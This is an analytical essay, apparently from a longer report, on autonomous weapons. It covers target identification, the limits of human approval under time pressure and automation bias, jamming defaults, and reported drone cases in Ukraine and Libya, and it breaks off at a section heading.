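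Wounds are even harder to identify. An infrared camera can show a warm body lying still in a ditch. The body could belong to a soldier who is asleep, unconscious from blood loss, or lying in wait with a rifle, and the law protects him from attack only if he is unconscious. Even a medic might need to touch him to be sure, and soldiers who fire from a distance can't do that either.

Engineers could program the robot to hold fire at any sign of surrender or injury. A false alarm would be a military setback rather than a humanitarian one, since it would only spare an enemy fighter. But enemy soldiers would soon learn which gestures stop the robot and use them to get close. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is already a war crime, and a robot that predictably holds fire would make it more tempting.

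The two recognition studies don't help with any of this, because they labelled objects but not what people were doing. A detector could score 100 on the "person" label and still fail to tell a surrendering soldier from an attacking one.

### Tests that could settle it

CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous weapons and other weapons hit unintended people or objects. If autonomous weapons did so less often, CNA argues, using them might count as one of the precautions the law requires. The rate of unintended hits is a better measure than whether the software obeys its rules. CNA compares the weapons to early self-driving cars, which one study found were five times more likely to crash than ordinary cars, although they were never at fault.

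A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same sensor pictures and the same time to decide, and would record every case in which they rightly held fire. It would also include a realistic number of harmless people. A trial with ten fighters and ten civilians would make almost any classifier look good, for the same reason the 20 radar tracks did. Testers would need people to play farmers with tools, shepherds with rifles, and soldiers who surrender, collapse or pretend to. A separate team would choose camouflage and decoys that the engineers had never seen.

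Testers would need about 15,000 independent encounters without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 5,000. Trials with role players are expensive, and role players don't behave like frightened people in a real war. An army could supplement the trials by running the software during real operations with no weapon connected, recording whom it would have attacked and finding out afterwards who they were. That last step is often difficult. In Kunar, the soldiers learned whom they had hit only because the district police told them an hour later.

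For weapons that attack only machines, the trials could be smaller and start now. The most useful figures would be how often the system confuses a crewed aircraft with a missile, or a bus with a tank, when the IFF is off, the radio links are down and the flight paths are typical of that war. The Tornado inquiry found that most of these conditions occurred on the same night.

Tests help only if someone acts on them. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before 2003 showed that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers didn't fully correct the problem, and the crews' training didn't cover it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping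 track of everything else in the sky.

Even if software did well at telling fighters from civilians, some doubt about identification would remain, because sensors don't detect some of the facts that decide a person's status. If soldiers with the same pictures did no better than chance when those facts were missing, neither the soldiers nor the software would have made a positive identification, and neither should fire.

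## Does human approval work at the speed and scale of combat?

Several rules for armed robots depend on whether a person approves each shot. A gun that selects a human target and waits for an operator to approve the shot falls outside the ICRC's proposed ban and needs no senior review under the Pentagon's directive. If the operator approves every target on the screen, the gun will shoot the same people as an autonomous one would, only after a delay.

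### What makes an approval a decision

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) sets three conditions for human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon has been tested and the operators trained. An approval can meet these conditions only if the person giving it has enough information and time, can refuse, and is responsible for the result.

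An operator needs the picture itself, its age, and some idea of who else is nearby, as well as the machine's conclusion. If he sees only a box marked "hostile", he can't check whether the software is right.

How much time an operator needs to approve an attack depends on what he already knows. Horowitz and Scharre count a fighter pilot's missile shot as meaningful control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide and may rely entirely on sensors and computers. But a pilot has usually been following the fight, while an operator who answers requests from many robots may be seeing each scene for the first time.

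An operator can refuse in practice only if refusing is about as easy as accepting. If accepting takes one click and refusing means explaining himself to a superior, he will probably accept too often. The default also matters, because a weapon that fires unless he objects will fire while he is distracted. Responsibility means he answers for the decision, but without the other three conditions he is mostly there to take the blame.

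The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires controls that clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It also calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but the operator who approves the attack need not be among them.

### Thirty-seven seconds to stop a missile

Suppose a ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying straight at it at a constant 680 metres a second, or about twice the speed of sound:

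$$t = \frac{25{,}000\ \text{m}}{680\ \text{m/s}} \approx 37\ \text{s}$$

The crew can't spend all 37 seconds deciding. Suppose the ship needs five seconds to track and identify the missile and two to launch an interceptor, which also averages 680 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. Because the two fly at the same speed, they meet halfway, so the interceptor must leave by the time the missile is 10 kilometres away. The missile reaches that point after 22 seconds. Tracking, identification and launch take seven of those, which leaves 15 for a person to decide.

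An operator can look at a symbol and press a button in 15 seconds, but waiting that long for approval leaves the ship no time for a second shot. If the ship fires without approval, its interceptor leaves after seven seconds and meets the missile about 10 kilometres out. If it misses, and the system detects the miss at once, there is just time for another shot. If four missiles arrive together, the operator has less than four seconds for each.

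Distance makes this worse by adding a delay. In *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, an article for a Royal Air Force journal, Guy Edwards puts the usual delay in operating aircraft remotely at one to five seconds. He expects people to oversee fast autonomous systems mainly by setting their limits in advance.

In this example, an operator who can only stop the weapon would have about seven seconds to prevent the first launch. After that, he could save a wrongly identified airliner only if the interceptor could be diverted or destroyed in flight.

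A robot watching a person can usually wait longer for an answer, unless that person is about to shoot at soldiers beside it.

### How many robots one operator can answer

If each approval takes 30 seconds of full attention, one operator can give at most 120 an hour. The operator can therefore serve at most 120 robots divided by the number of requests each robot makes per hour.

| Requests per robot per hour | Robots at the operator's limit | Robots if he is busy half the time |
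|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 4 | 2 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 |

The middle column assumes that each request arrives just as the operator finishes the last one, and that he never rests. If requests arrive at random, they queue. For a fixed handling time *S* and an operator who is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, the average wait before he starts on a request is:

$$W = \frac{\rho S}{2(1-\rho)}$$

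If *S* is 30 seconds, the average wait is 15 seconds when the operator is busy half the time, but two and a quarter minutes when he is busy 90 per cent of the time. These figures assume that requests arrive at random, which is optimistic because robots in the same firefight tend to send them at the same moment. If ten requests arrive at once, the last waits four and a half minutes before the operator looks at the target, who may have surrendered by then.

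Canning complained that the Navy had "welded" an operator to every armed vehicle. Having operators approve requests would solve most of that problem on a quiet patrol, when each robot sends one request an hour. In a firefight, when each robot sends one every minute, an operator can handle only one or two robots, which is close to the arrangement Canning wanted to escape. A force with enough operators for an average day would have too few in battle.

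An overloaded operator can always catch up by reviewing each request less carefully. At five seconds per request, he could approve 720 an hour, and the force would seem to need far fewer people. So anyone who claims that one person can supervise a given number of robots should state how long that person spends on each decision and how many mistakes he catches in that time.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

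Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets for it at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under, had some university education, and had taken the same test in 2022.

Each participant used the shape of the wings and tails to judge whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

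In the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that the cadets switched about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

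Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does, because cadets differ from the public in other ways. The cadets also volunteered for the survey and answered it without being under fire. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested. That response is sensible when the claim is true, but it makes a false claim about testing dangerous.

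The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that distrust was more common than excessive trust. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, and its trial totals are about what they would be if it included every easy round with AI advice. If so, many of the supposed rejections came from people who were already right and had no reason to switch. The paper's historical example of distrust, the *Vincennes*, is also a poor fit, because Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly but had not identified it as an airliner.

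In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a missile.

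When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. They could study the reappearing image for as long as they liked, but it gave them no new evidence. People who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first seen enemies, which is mildly reassuring.

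Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military procedure, and the participants were not recruited as soldiers. Participants also had some reason to defer to the robot, because they had only a shaky memory to weigh against its assessment. The cadets could check the aircraft for themselves. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that an approver needs independent evidence more than reminders to be careful.

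Better software may make this harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications has little reason to examine the next one closely.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. In an experiment on planning healthy meals, such measures reduced excessive trust. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it, so deciding first is not enough when the evidence is poor.

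### Accepting targets from a list

The US military's use of AI in the Iran war shows how a person might approve a target without having judged it. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted intelligence data and flagged potential targets for commanders. These tools work with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, one Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

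Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Checking 5,000 targets for 30 seconds each would take about 42 hours, or five or six people working eight-hour shifts. Checking each for half an hour would take more than 300 people. An army can easily find enough people to glance at every target, but investigating each one properly would use up much of the staff that the software saved.

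GZERO Media also relays an account by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. He had responsibility and could presumably have refused, but he lacked information. The account is second-hand and describes only one man's experience, and it doesn't show that any target he accepted was wrong. He may also have only been passing targets on to the next stage, since the software mainly speeds up the steps before anyone authorises a strike.

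Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "We follow the law and humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to Lyngaas. His statement and the targeter's account can both be true, because a commander still gives the order. Whether the commander exercises judgment depends on what the earlier stages checked. Several people can approve a target without anyone examining the evidence if each assumes that someone else did. Officials often cite a policy that requires a human in the loop, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such requirement exists.

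In February 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the children killed range from about 120 to 168. Some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI was partly to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human analysts. By their account, the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers could scrutinise. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school.

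If that account is right, the reviewers had plenty of time and the power to refuse, but their information was out of date. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at newer pictures. Software that flagged the changes might have saved the children. Much of the account rests on unnamed sources and on how such reviews normally work, so it doesn't establish what happened in this review.

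Israel's use of software called Lavender in Gaza is harder to judge. Early reports said operators had only seconds to approve the people it suggested. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made the most important human decision, how much doubt to tolerate, before operators saw any names.

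### When the link is jammed

An operator can't approve anything if the enemy has jammed the robot's radio link, so designers have to decide beforehand what the robot will do:

- **Hold fire.** It attacks nothing until the link returns. This is safest for civilians, but an enemy with a jammer can disarm every robot in range.
- **Return.** It travels back to its base or to a place where the link works. An enemy can then use jamming to drive robots away from the soldiers they are protecting.
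- **Continue under earlier authority.** It carries on with attacks that someone approved before the link failed. Jamming gains the enemy less, but nobody can call off an attack if the situation changes.

The narrow version of the third option lets the robot finish attacking a target that an operator has already chosen. The Department of Defense adopted this version in 2012 for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which could not go on to attack targets or "specific target groups" that an operator had not selected. The broad version lets the robot search for new targets of an approved type, which makes it an autonomous weapon for as long as the jamming lasts.

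A weapon whose link is jammed can't receive more input from its operator, so the 2023 directive would require it to stop if it could no longer keep within the intended time and area. The exemptions for supervised weapons raise a similar problem, because a gun that keeps firing after its link fails may no longer be supervised.

The default could also depend on the target. Canning's rule would suggest that the robot continue to attack machines but hold fire against people. An approval to attack a launcher may still be sound after ten minutes if the surroundings haven't changed, but a man can make an approval to attack him out of date by raising his hands. Designers could make each approval expire after a set time, with a much shorter limit for people.

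None of these defaults protects against a forged approval, because a robot that receives a convincing false command does not detect a lost link. Edwards cites the reported hijacking of an American RQ-170 drone in 2011 as a sign that enemies can deceive uncrewed aircraft as well as jam them.

### Approving one target or a class of targets

A commander can avoid many of these delays by approving a class of targets in a set area for a set period. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of experts, describes this approach in C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. The commander decides when to switch the system on and can switch it off at any time. Its computer uses constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to set the zones in which the gun may fire. The gun's rounds destroy themselves if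 they miss.

The commander has made a real decision, because he knows what the gun will shoot at, where and for how long, and can judge those facts calmly in advance. When someone at the meeting asked whether the system's speed left enough time to intervene, a speaker replied that it operated for limited periods. That doesn't fully answer the question, because a short period limits how many mistakes the gun can make but doesn't give anyone time to stop the first one. The speaker also said that there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years. Another speaker said that Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against rockets in a similar way, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft.

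An operator who approves targets one by one may get tired and miss an error, but each wrong approval permits only one wrong attack. If a commander approves a class of targets and the target profile is faulty, the weapon can repeat the same mistake against everything that fits the profile. Horowitz and Scharre describe this risk of a single failure leading to many wrong attacks as a new danger of autonomous weapons. A limit on the number of shots would help, because the weapon would have to stop until a person approved more, before the damage became large.

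Approving a class of targets in advance works best when the facts behind the decision won't change during the approved period. A shell falling towards a base can't become a civilian object. But a commander who approves attacks on "armed men in the valley until noon" hasn't assessed any of the men individually, and he can't know which of them will surrender or turn out to be civilians. Approving each target separately at least makes it possible for someone to notice this before an attack.

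### What would show that approval is worth the delay

At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. To test whether approval helps, researchers would have to measure which attacks people refuse. Let *w* be the share of a machine's proposed attacks that are wrong, *r* the share of those that the approver refuses, and *q* the share of correct proposals that he refuses. Then:

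$$\text{share of approved attacks that are wrong} = \frac{w(1-r)}{w(1-r)+(1-w)(1-q)}$$

Suppose a machine proposes attacks on 100 people, of whom 90 are fighters and 10 are civilians. A careful approver refuses nine of the fighters and six of the civilians, so 4 of the 85 people he approves are civilians, or about 5 per cent. A second approver also refuses nine fighters but only one civilian, so 9 of the 90 people he approves are civilians, or 10 per cent. His ten refusals might look like independent judgment in a report, but the attacks he approves are no more accurate than the machine's proposals.

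A useful trial would put serving soldiers through the same realistic scenarios under three arrangements. In the first, the machine would attack within an approved area and period. In the second, an operator would approve each target. In the third, the operator would identify the target from the raw images before seeing the machine's answer. The researchers would vary the time allowed and the number of robots per operator. They would count the civilians attacked, the fighters who escaped, and any friendly soldiers who would have died during the delay. Most participants should be experienced targeters and sergeants, since Kahn and colleagues tested only cadets.

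Armies could also insert known false targets into operators' queues during exercises and record how many the operators catch. That would show whether operators' attention declines after several hours or after a long run of correct suggestions.

Records from real wars are a weaker test of human approval. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm rose when US forces introduced AI into targeting in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. But the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time, and comparing harm before and after can't isolate the effect of the human approvers. To measure that effect, an army would have to keep a record of the proposed targets that approvers rejected and later find out who those targets were.

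If the careful approver's results held up in such trials, requiring approval for attacks on people would save six civilians for every 100 proposals. It would also mean missing nine fighters and accepting whatever harm the delay caused. Many commanders would accept that on an ordinary patrol, though perhaps not while the enemy was overrunning their position. If real operators performed more like the second approver, the force would do better to give them fewer robots and better pictures, or to stop letting the machine propose people as targets.

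## Do armed forces keep to the distinction in war?

Public evidence suggests that armed forces have mostly kept to the distinction so far. They let machines fire by themselves mainly at missiles and drones, and when software helps to attack people, an operator has usually chosen the target. The reason may be more technical than principled, since a drone is easier to recognise than a human fighter. The pressure to depart from this pattern is strongest in the war in Ukraine, because both sides badly need weapons that react within seconds and work without a radio link.

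### Guns and interceptors against drones

Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered drones against Kyiv in late summer 2026. Most of Ukraine's interceptor drones are too slow to catch them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026) reports that the jet-powered drones can leave mobile gun crews as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute.

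Ukraine has responded by automating more of the engagement. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov described a gun turret in May 2026, in a statement carried in *AI turret for intercepting enemy drones has seen combat use*, and an interceptor drone in June, in *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* covers the turrets that appeared in Kyiv in October, and RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"* describes a planned battery called ALITA. The operator's part varies a good deal:

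| System | What the machine does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Gun turret, May 2026 | Detects a drone, tracks it and calculates its path | Confirms the shot with one button |
| Interceptor drone, June 2026 | Flies to the target, recognises it, locks on and destroys it | Selects the target and orders the strike |
| Turrets in Kyiv, October 2026 | Detect drones and can open fire | Nothing directly, by Babel's account |
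| ALITA, planned | Launches interceptors when it detects a threat | Gives the final order; two people run 64 interceptors |

Fedorov said that the June interceptor automates 95 per cent of the process. The other 5 per cent includes choosing the target and ordering the strike, so a person still has full authority over each engagement.

It is less clear who decides when the Kyiv turrets fire. *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (not the American research organisation), quotes the air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, as saying that they use AI "to eliminate the human factor". But the Kyiv Independent quotes him as saying that AI had eliminated "human error", and describes turrets that use AI to aim. A gun that aims itself can still require a person to fire it. RBC-Ukraine had earlier reported that the government bars AI from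 the final stage of an interception. Ukraine may have relaxed that rule, or an operator may still authorise each burst.

Canning's rule would let the turrets fire without human approval, because nobody is aboard the drones. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, but some of these guns stand on bridges in a capital city, where bullets that miss could hit civilians. Gun crews outside Kyiv work within fixed firing sectors to protect civilians and friendly aircraft, according to The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026). Engineers could program similar sectors into a turret.

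### Shoot-downs that only one side has counted

The published results come from Ukrainian officials, units and manufacturers. Ihnat said the turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including the large Geran-5, but that they have a range of only a little over a kilometre and need a suitable angle of attack. In late October the defence ministry said turrets had shot down dozens of drones over Kyiv in a month. It also said they had shot down more than 60 targets in a project that lets companies defend their own sites, according to UA.News' *A private military company destroyed more than 60 aerial targets*. Vivdych (2026) noted in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv* that the ministry had given the same figure two weeks earlier for all private teams, so other weapons may have shot down some of those targets.

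A brigade also claims that its armed ground robot shot down a jet-powered drone on November 23 (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). A picture of the drone in the gun sight is decent evidence of the target, but it can't show who decided to fire.

Figures for air defence as a whole are more complete but show little about automation. For the week of November 22 to 28, the General Staff counted 1,126 jet-powered drones and said Ukrainian forces destroyed 871, or 77 per cent, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Aircraft, missiles, jamming, gun crews and interceptor drones all took part. In October about a third of the drones had got through. Ukraine hasn't disclosed what improved its results, though Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) suggests that better use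 of interceptor drones may be the reason. Nobody has published an independent technical evaluation of the interceptor that Fedorov praised, as TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones capables de traquer* notes.

All these figures also leave out mistakes. To judge whether a turret can safely fire by itself, outsiders would need to know how often it locked on to a friendly drone, a helicopter or a bird.

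### Faster approvals for American counter-drone weapons

The US Department of War also wants to field counter-drone weapons faster. Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a memorandum on this in late September 2026 and a corrected copy dated November 5. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer printed the department's summary of the first version. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

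In the corrected copy, Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, according to Vincent. The corrections remove a deputy general counsel from the process and send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. They also delete a line about the deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a fielding review.

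The memorandum speeds up buying and fielding. According to the department's summary, it doesn't change the rules on operational use, so it doesn't authorise a machine to fire without an operator. The summary lists four barriers: network approvals, radio spectrum, weapons safety and legal review. The senior review of autonomous weapons isn't one of them.

It could still change how carefully officials review a weapon. An official who refuses a request must justify the refusal to the task force in writing, so approving is easier. That may be reasonable for a gun that shoots at drones over a base, but it would be a bad practice for weapons that select people as targets.

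### When an operator picks the target and software finishes the attack

When drones attack soldiers and vehicles in Ukraine, an operator usually finds and designates the target on a screen, and software steers the drone through the last seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides use it routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides when to use the technology. In its tests that month, a drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

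Because a person has chosen the target, the attack comes close to Canning's "let men target men", although he also wanted the operator to control the weapon. That control can fail during the final approach. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and if jamming has cut the link, nobody can break off the attack in that time.

Operators of armed ground robots generally keep more control, because they drive the robot and aim its gun remotely. Canning wanted operators to have this control when the targets are people.

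South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, by contrast, finds people by itself. Samsung Techwin developed it in the 2000s to guard the border with North Korea. It combines a machine gun with ordinary and infrared cameras that watch for intruders in a zone closed to almost everyone. Press accounts described an automatic firing mode, but the company later said that the gun could not fire without a human order. There is no confirmed case of the gun shooting anyone by itself, and the public has no source other than the maker for how it works. If the company is right, the gun falls outside the ICRC's proposed ban, though a software change might be enough to let it fire without a human order.

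### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The most direct claim that machines have chosen people to attack comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He told New Scientist that Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. RBC-Ukraine reports that they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to an AI mode called "Terminator", searched an area and attacked whatever enemy targets they found. Nobody could watch through their cameras or call them back. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as Kokhanovskyy put it.

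If he is right, someone sent machines to attack people without an operator choosing the targets, which both Canning and the ICRC would forbid. But the evidence is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies its account with "if confirmed", and 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that no video or other proof has been published. The bodies don't prove it either, because the battlefield was full of shells, mines and piloted drones that could have killed these people. Even if the quadcopters did, their target may have been the truck.

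Kokhanovskyy says it was a single experiment, and RBC-Ukraine adds that his current company was not involved. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone unit, told reporters that his soldiers use no drones that select and hit targets without an operator, though he can speak only for his own unit.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for a Russian strike on July 6, 2026, is much better, but the drones in that case were probably searching for an object. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Hindustan Times, operators sent about six small drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front, and left the software to find a target it had been trained to recognise, most likely propane tanks. One drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, and three people who had been sheltering nearby died.

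Investigators found cameras in the drone wreckage but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Two of the drones contained Nvidia minicomputers with unencrypted files, including terrain pictures for navigation and code specifying what to attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. The Ukrainian officials and commanders had a stake in the story, but they had physical evidence that others could examine.

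Whether the attack broke Canning's rule depends on whether the petrol station supplied Ukrainian forces. If it did, its tanks might have been a military objective, and his tables would have let a machine attack them. The ICRC would have excluded them, because a petrol station is not a military objective by its nature and there were civilians all around. Limiting the machine to objects did not protect the people who died when it missed. The same kind of software could also look for people, since "person" is among the categories such systems typically learn, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

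### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

People who claim that robots have already hunted humans usually cite the older case, Libya. The claim goes back to a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reproduces the relevant paragraphs.

The panel described fighting in 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other munitions had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

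The panel wrote that people were among the targets, but not that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or had attacked a person in its autonomous mode. Nor did it write which weapon had hit which target. Because the panel used the word "or", piloted drones could have done all the hunting of people. The panel also mentioned "significant casualties", which a 2021 article in The Verge takes to mean casualties among Haftar's troops, but in the panel's text the phrase comes immediately after Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to describe losses of those systems.

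The maker's statements don't settle the matter. STM's publicity said that the drone used machine learning against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", but after the panel's report the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), legal analysts at West Point read the panel's report as uncertain about human deaths. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further than the panel and treats the autonomous attack on retreating fighters as a fact.

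### Losing by waiting

The competitive argument for giving up the distinction is that a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. According to UNIAN's *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами*, President Zelensky thinks drones will eventually attack people by themselves.

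The argument is strong for air defence. A drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in about seven seconds, so an operator who takes two seconds to confirm the target uses more than a quarter of the time a turret has to shoot. Trained operators are also scarce. The Ukrainian company SkyFall says it could build 50,000 interceptors a month, but there are too few people to fly them. Yet ALITA's planners expect to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer staff while still leaving the final order to a person.

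This argument is weaker for attacks on people, because last-mile autonomy already supplies much of the advantage. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, claims that its target-lock module, which starts at $150, raises hit rates two to five times, and the operator still picks the target. A drone that chooses its own targets has the further advantage of needing no link that an enemy could jam or trace back to the operator. But an army could reserve such drones for attacks on objects. And if Kokhanovskyy's story is true, Ukraine had a weapon in 2024 that attacked people by itself and chose not to adopt it, even while fighting a larger army.

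Governments may also be racing to match weapons that their rivals don't have. In January Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified the demonstration. Such claims are good reason for generals to worry, but not necessarily to copy the weapons.

### Friendly aircraft and foreign suppliers

An army that lets weapons fire automatically may hit its own side. Fighter aircraft are the main defence against Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Ihnat, and pilots often have to use their cannon because they have so few missiles. They therefore chase drones through airspace that automatic weapons also cover. A machine gun with a range of a kilometre is a limited danger to them, but ALITA's interceptors are meant to reach 450 kilometres an hour, and their planned targets include helicopters. Russia and Ukraine fly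 some of the same helicopter types, so an interceptor could kill a Ukrainian crew even if its software identified the type correctly.

Ukraine also has to think about its suppliers. At the end of November, Zelensky was waiting for news of interceptor missiles and had told officials to contact partners who had not delivered promised aid. Some of the governments that support Ukraine, such as Belgium's, want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They would probably find it harder to send more aid if a Ukrainian drone selected a civilian as its target. Russia has much less of this reason for restraint, so it may be less likely to hold back.

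### Robots that answer robots

Attacks by machines on machines could start or widen a war, because each side may treat the destruction of its robot as an attack that calls for a response. Suppose a surveillance drone strays across a disputed border and an automatic gun shoots it down. A robot on the other side detects the gunfire and destroys the gun with a missile, killing two army technicians who were servicing it. Canning's rule allows both attacks, and both could happen within a minute or two, before either government has decided to fight.

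Let *k* be the average number of automatic counterattacks that each attack sets off. If *k* is less than 1, the expected number of attacks, counting the first, is:

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

If *k* is 0.5, the exchange consists of two attacks on average, and if *k* is 0.9, it consists of ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the expected number of attacks is limited only by the supply of weapons or by someone switching them off. Nobody knows the real value of *k*, and it would change during a crisis, but when it is near 1, a slightly greater readiness to return fire greatly increases the expected number of attacks. A government could lower *k* by letting machines shoot at whatever is flying towards them but requiring a person to approve any attack on the place it came from.

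Russell lists accidental escalation among the practical objections to autonomous weapons. A false alarm could lead to real automated retaliation, a risk that Russell says military planners already take seriously. No known war has started this way.

Losing a machine can also be easier to forgive than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that the expected 150 deaths were not proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But a person had hours to make that decision, whereas an automatic system might have retaliated at once. Leaders may also send robots on provocative missions for which they would not risk a pilot.

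Russell doubts that wars between robot armies would spare people, because he thinks wars end when death and destruction become intolerable for one side or both. If he is right, a government whose robots are losing will look for targets that hurt the enemy more.

### Records that would show who chose the target

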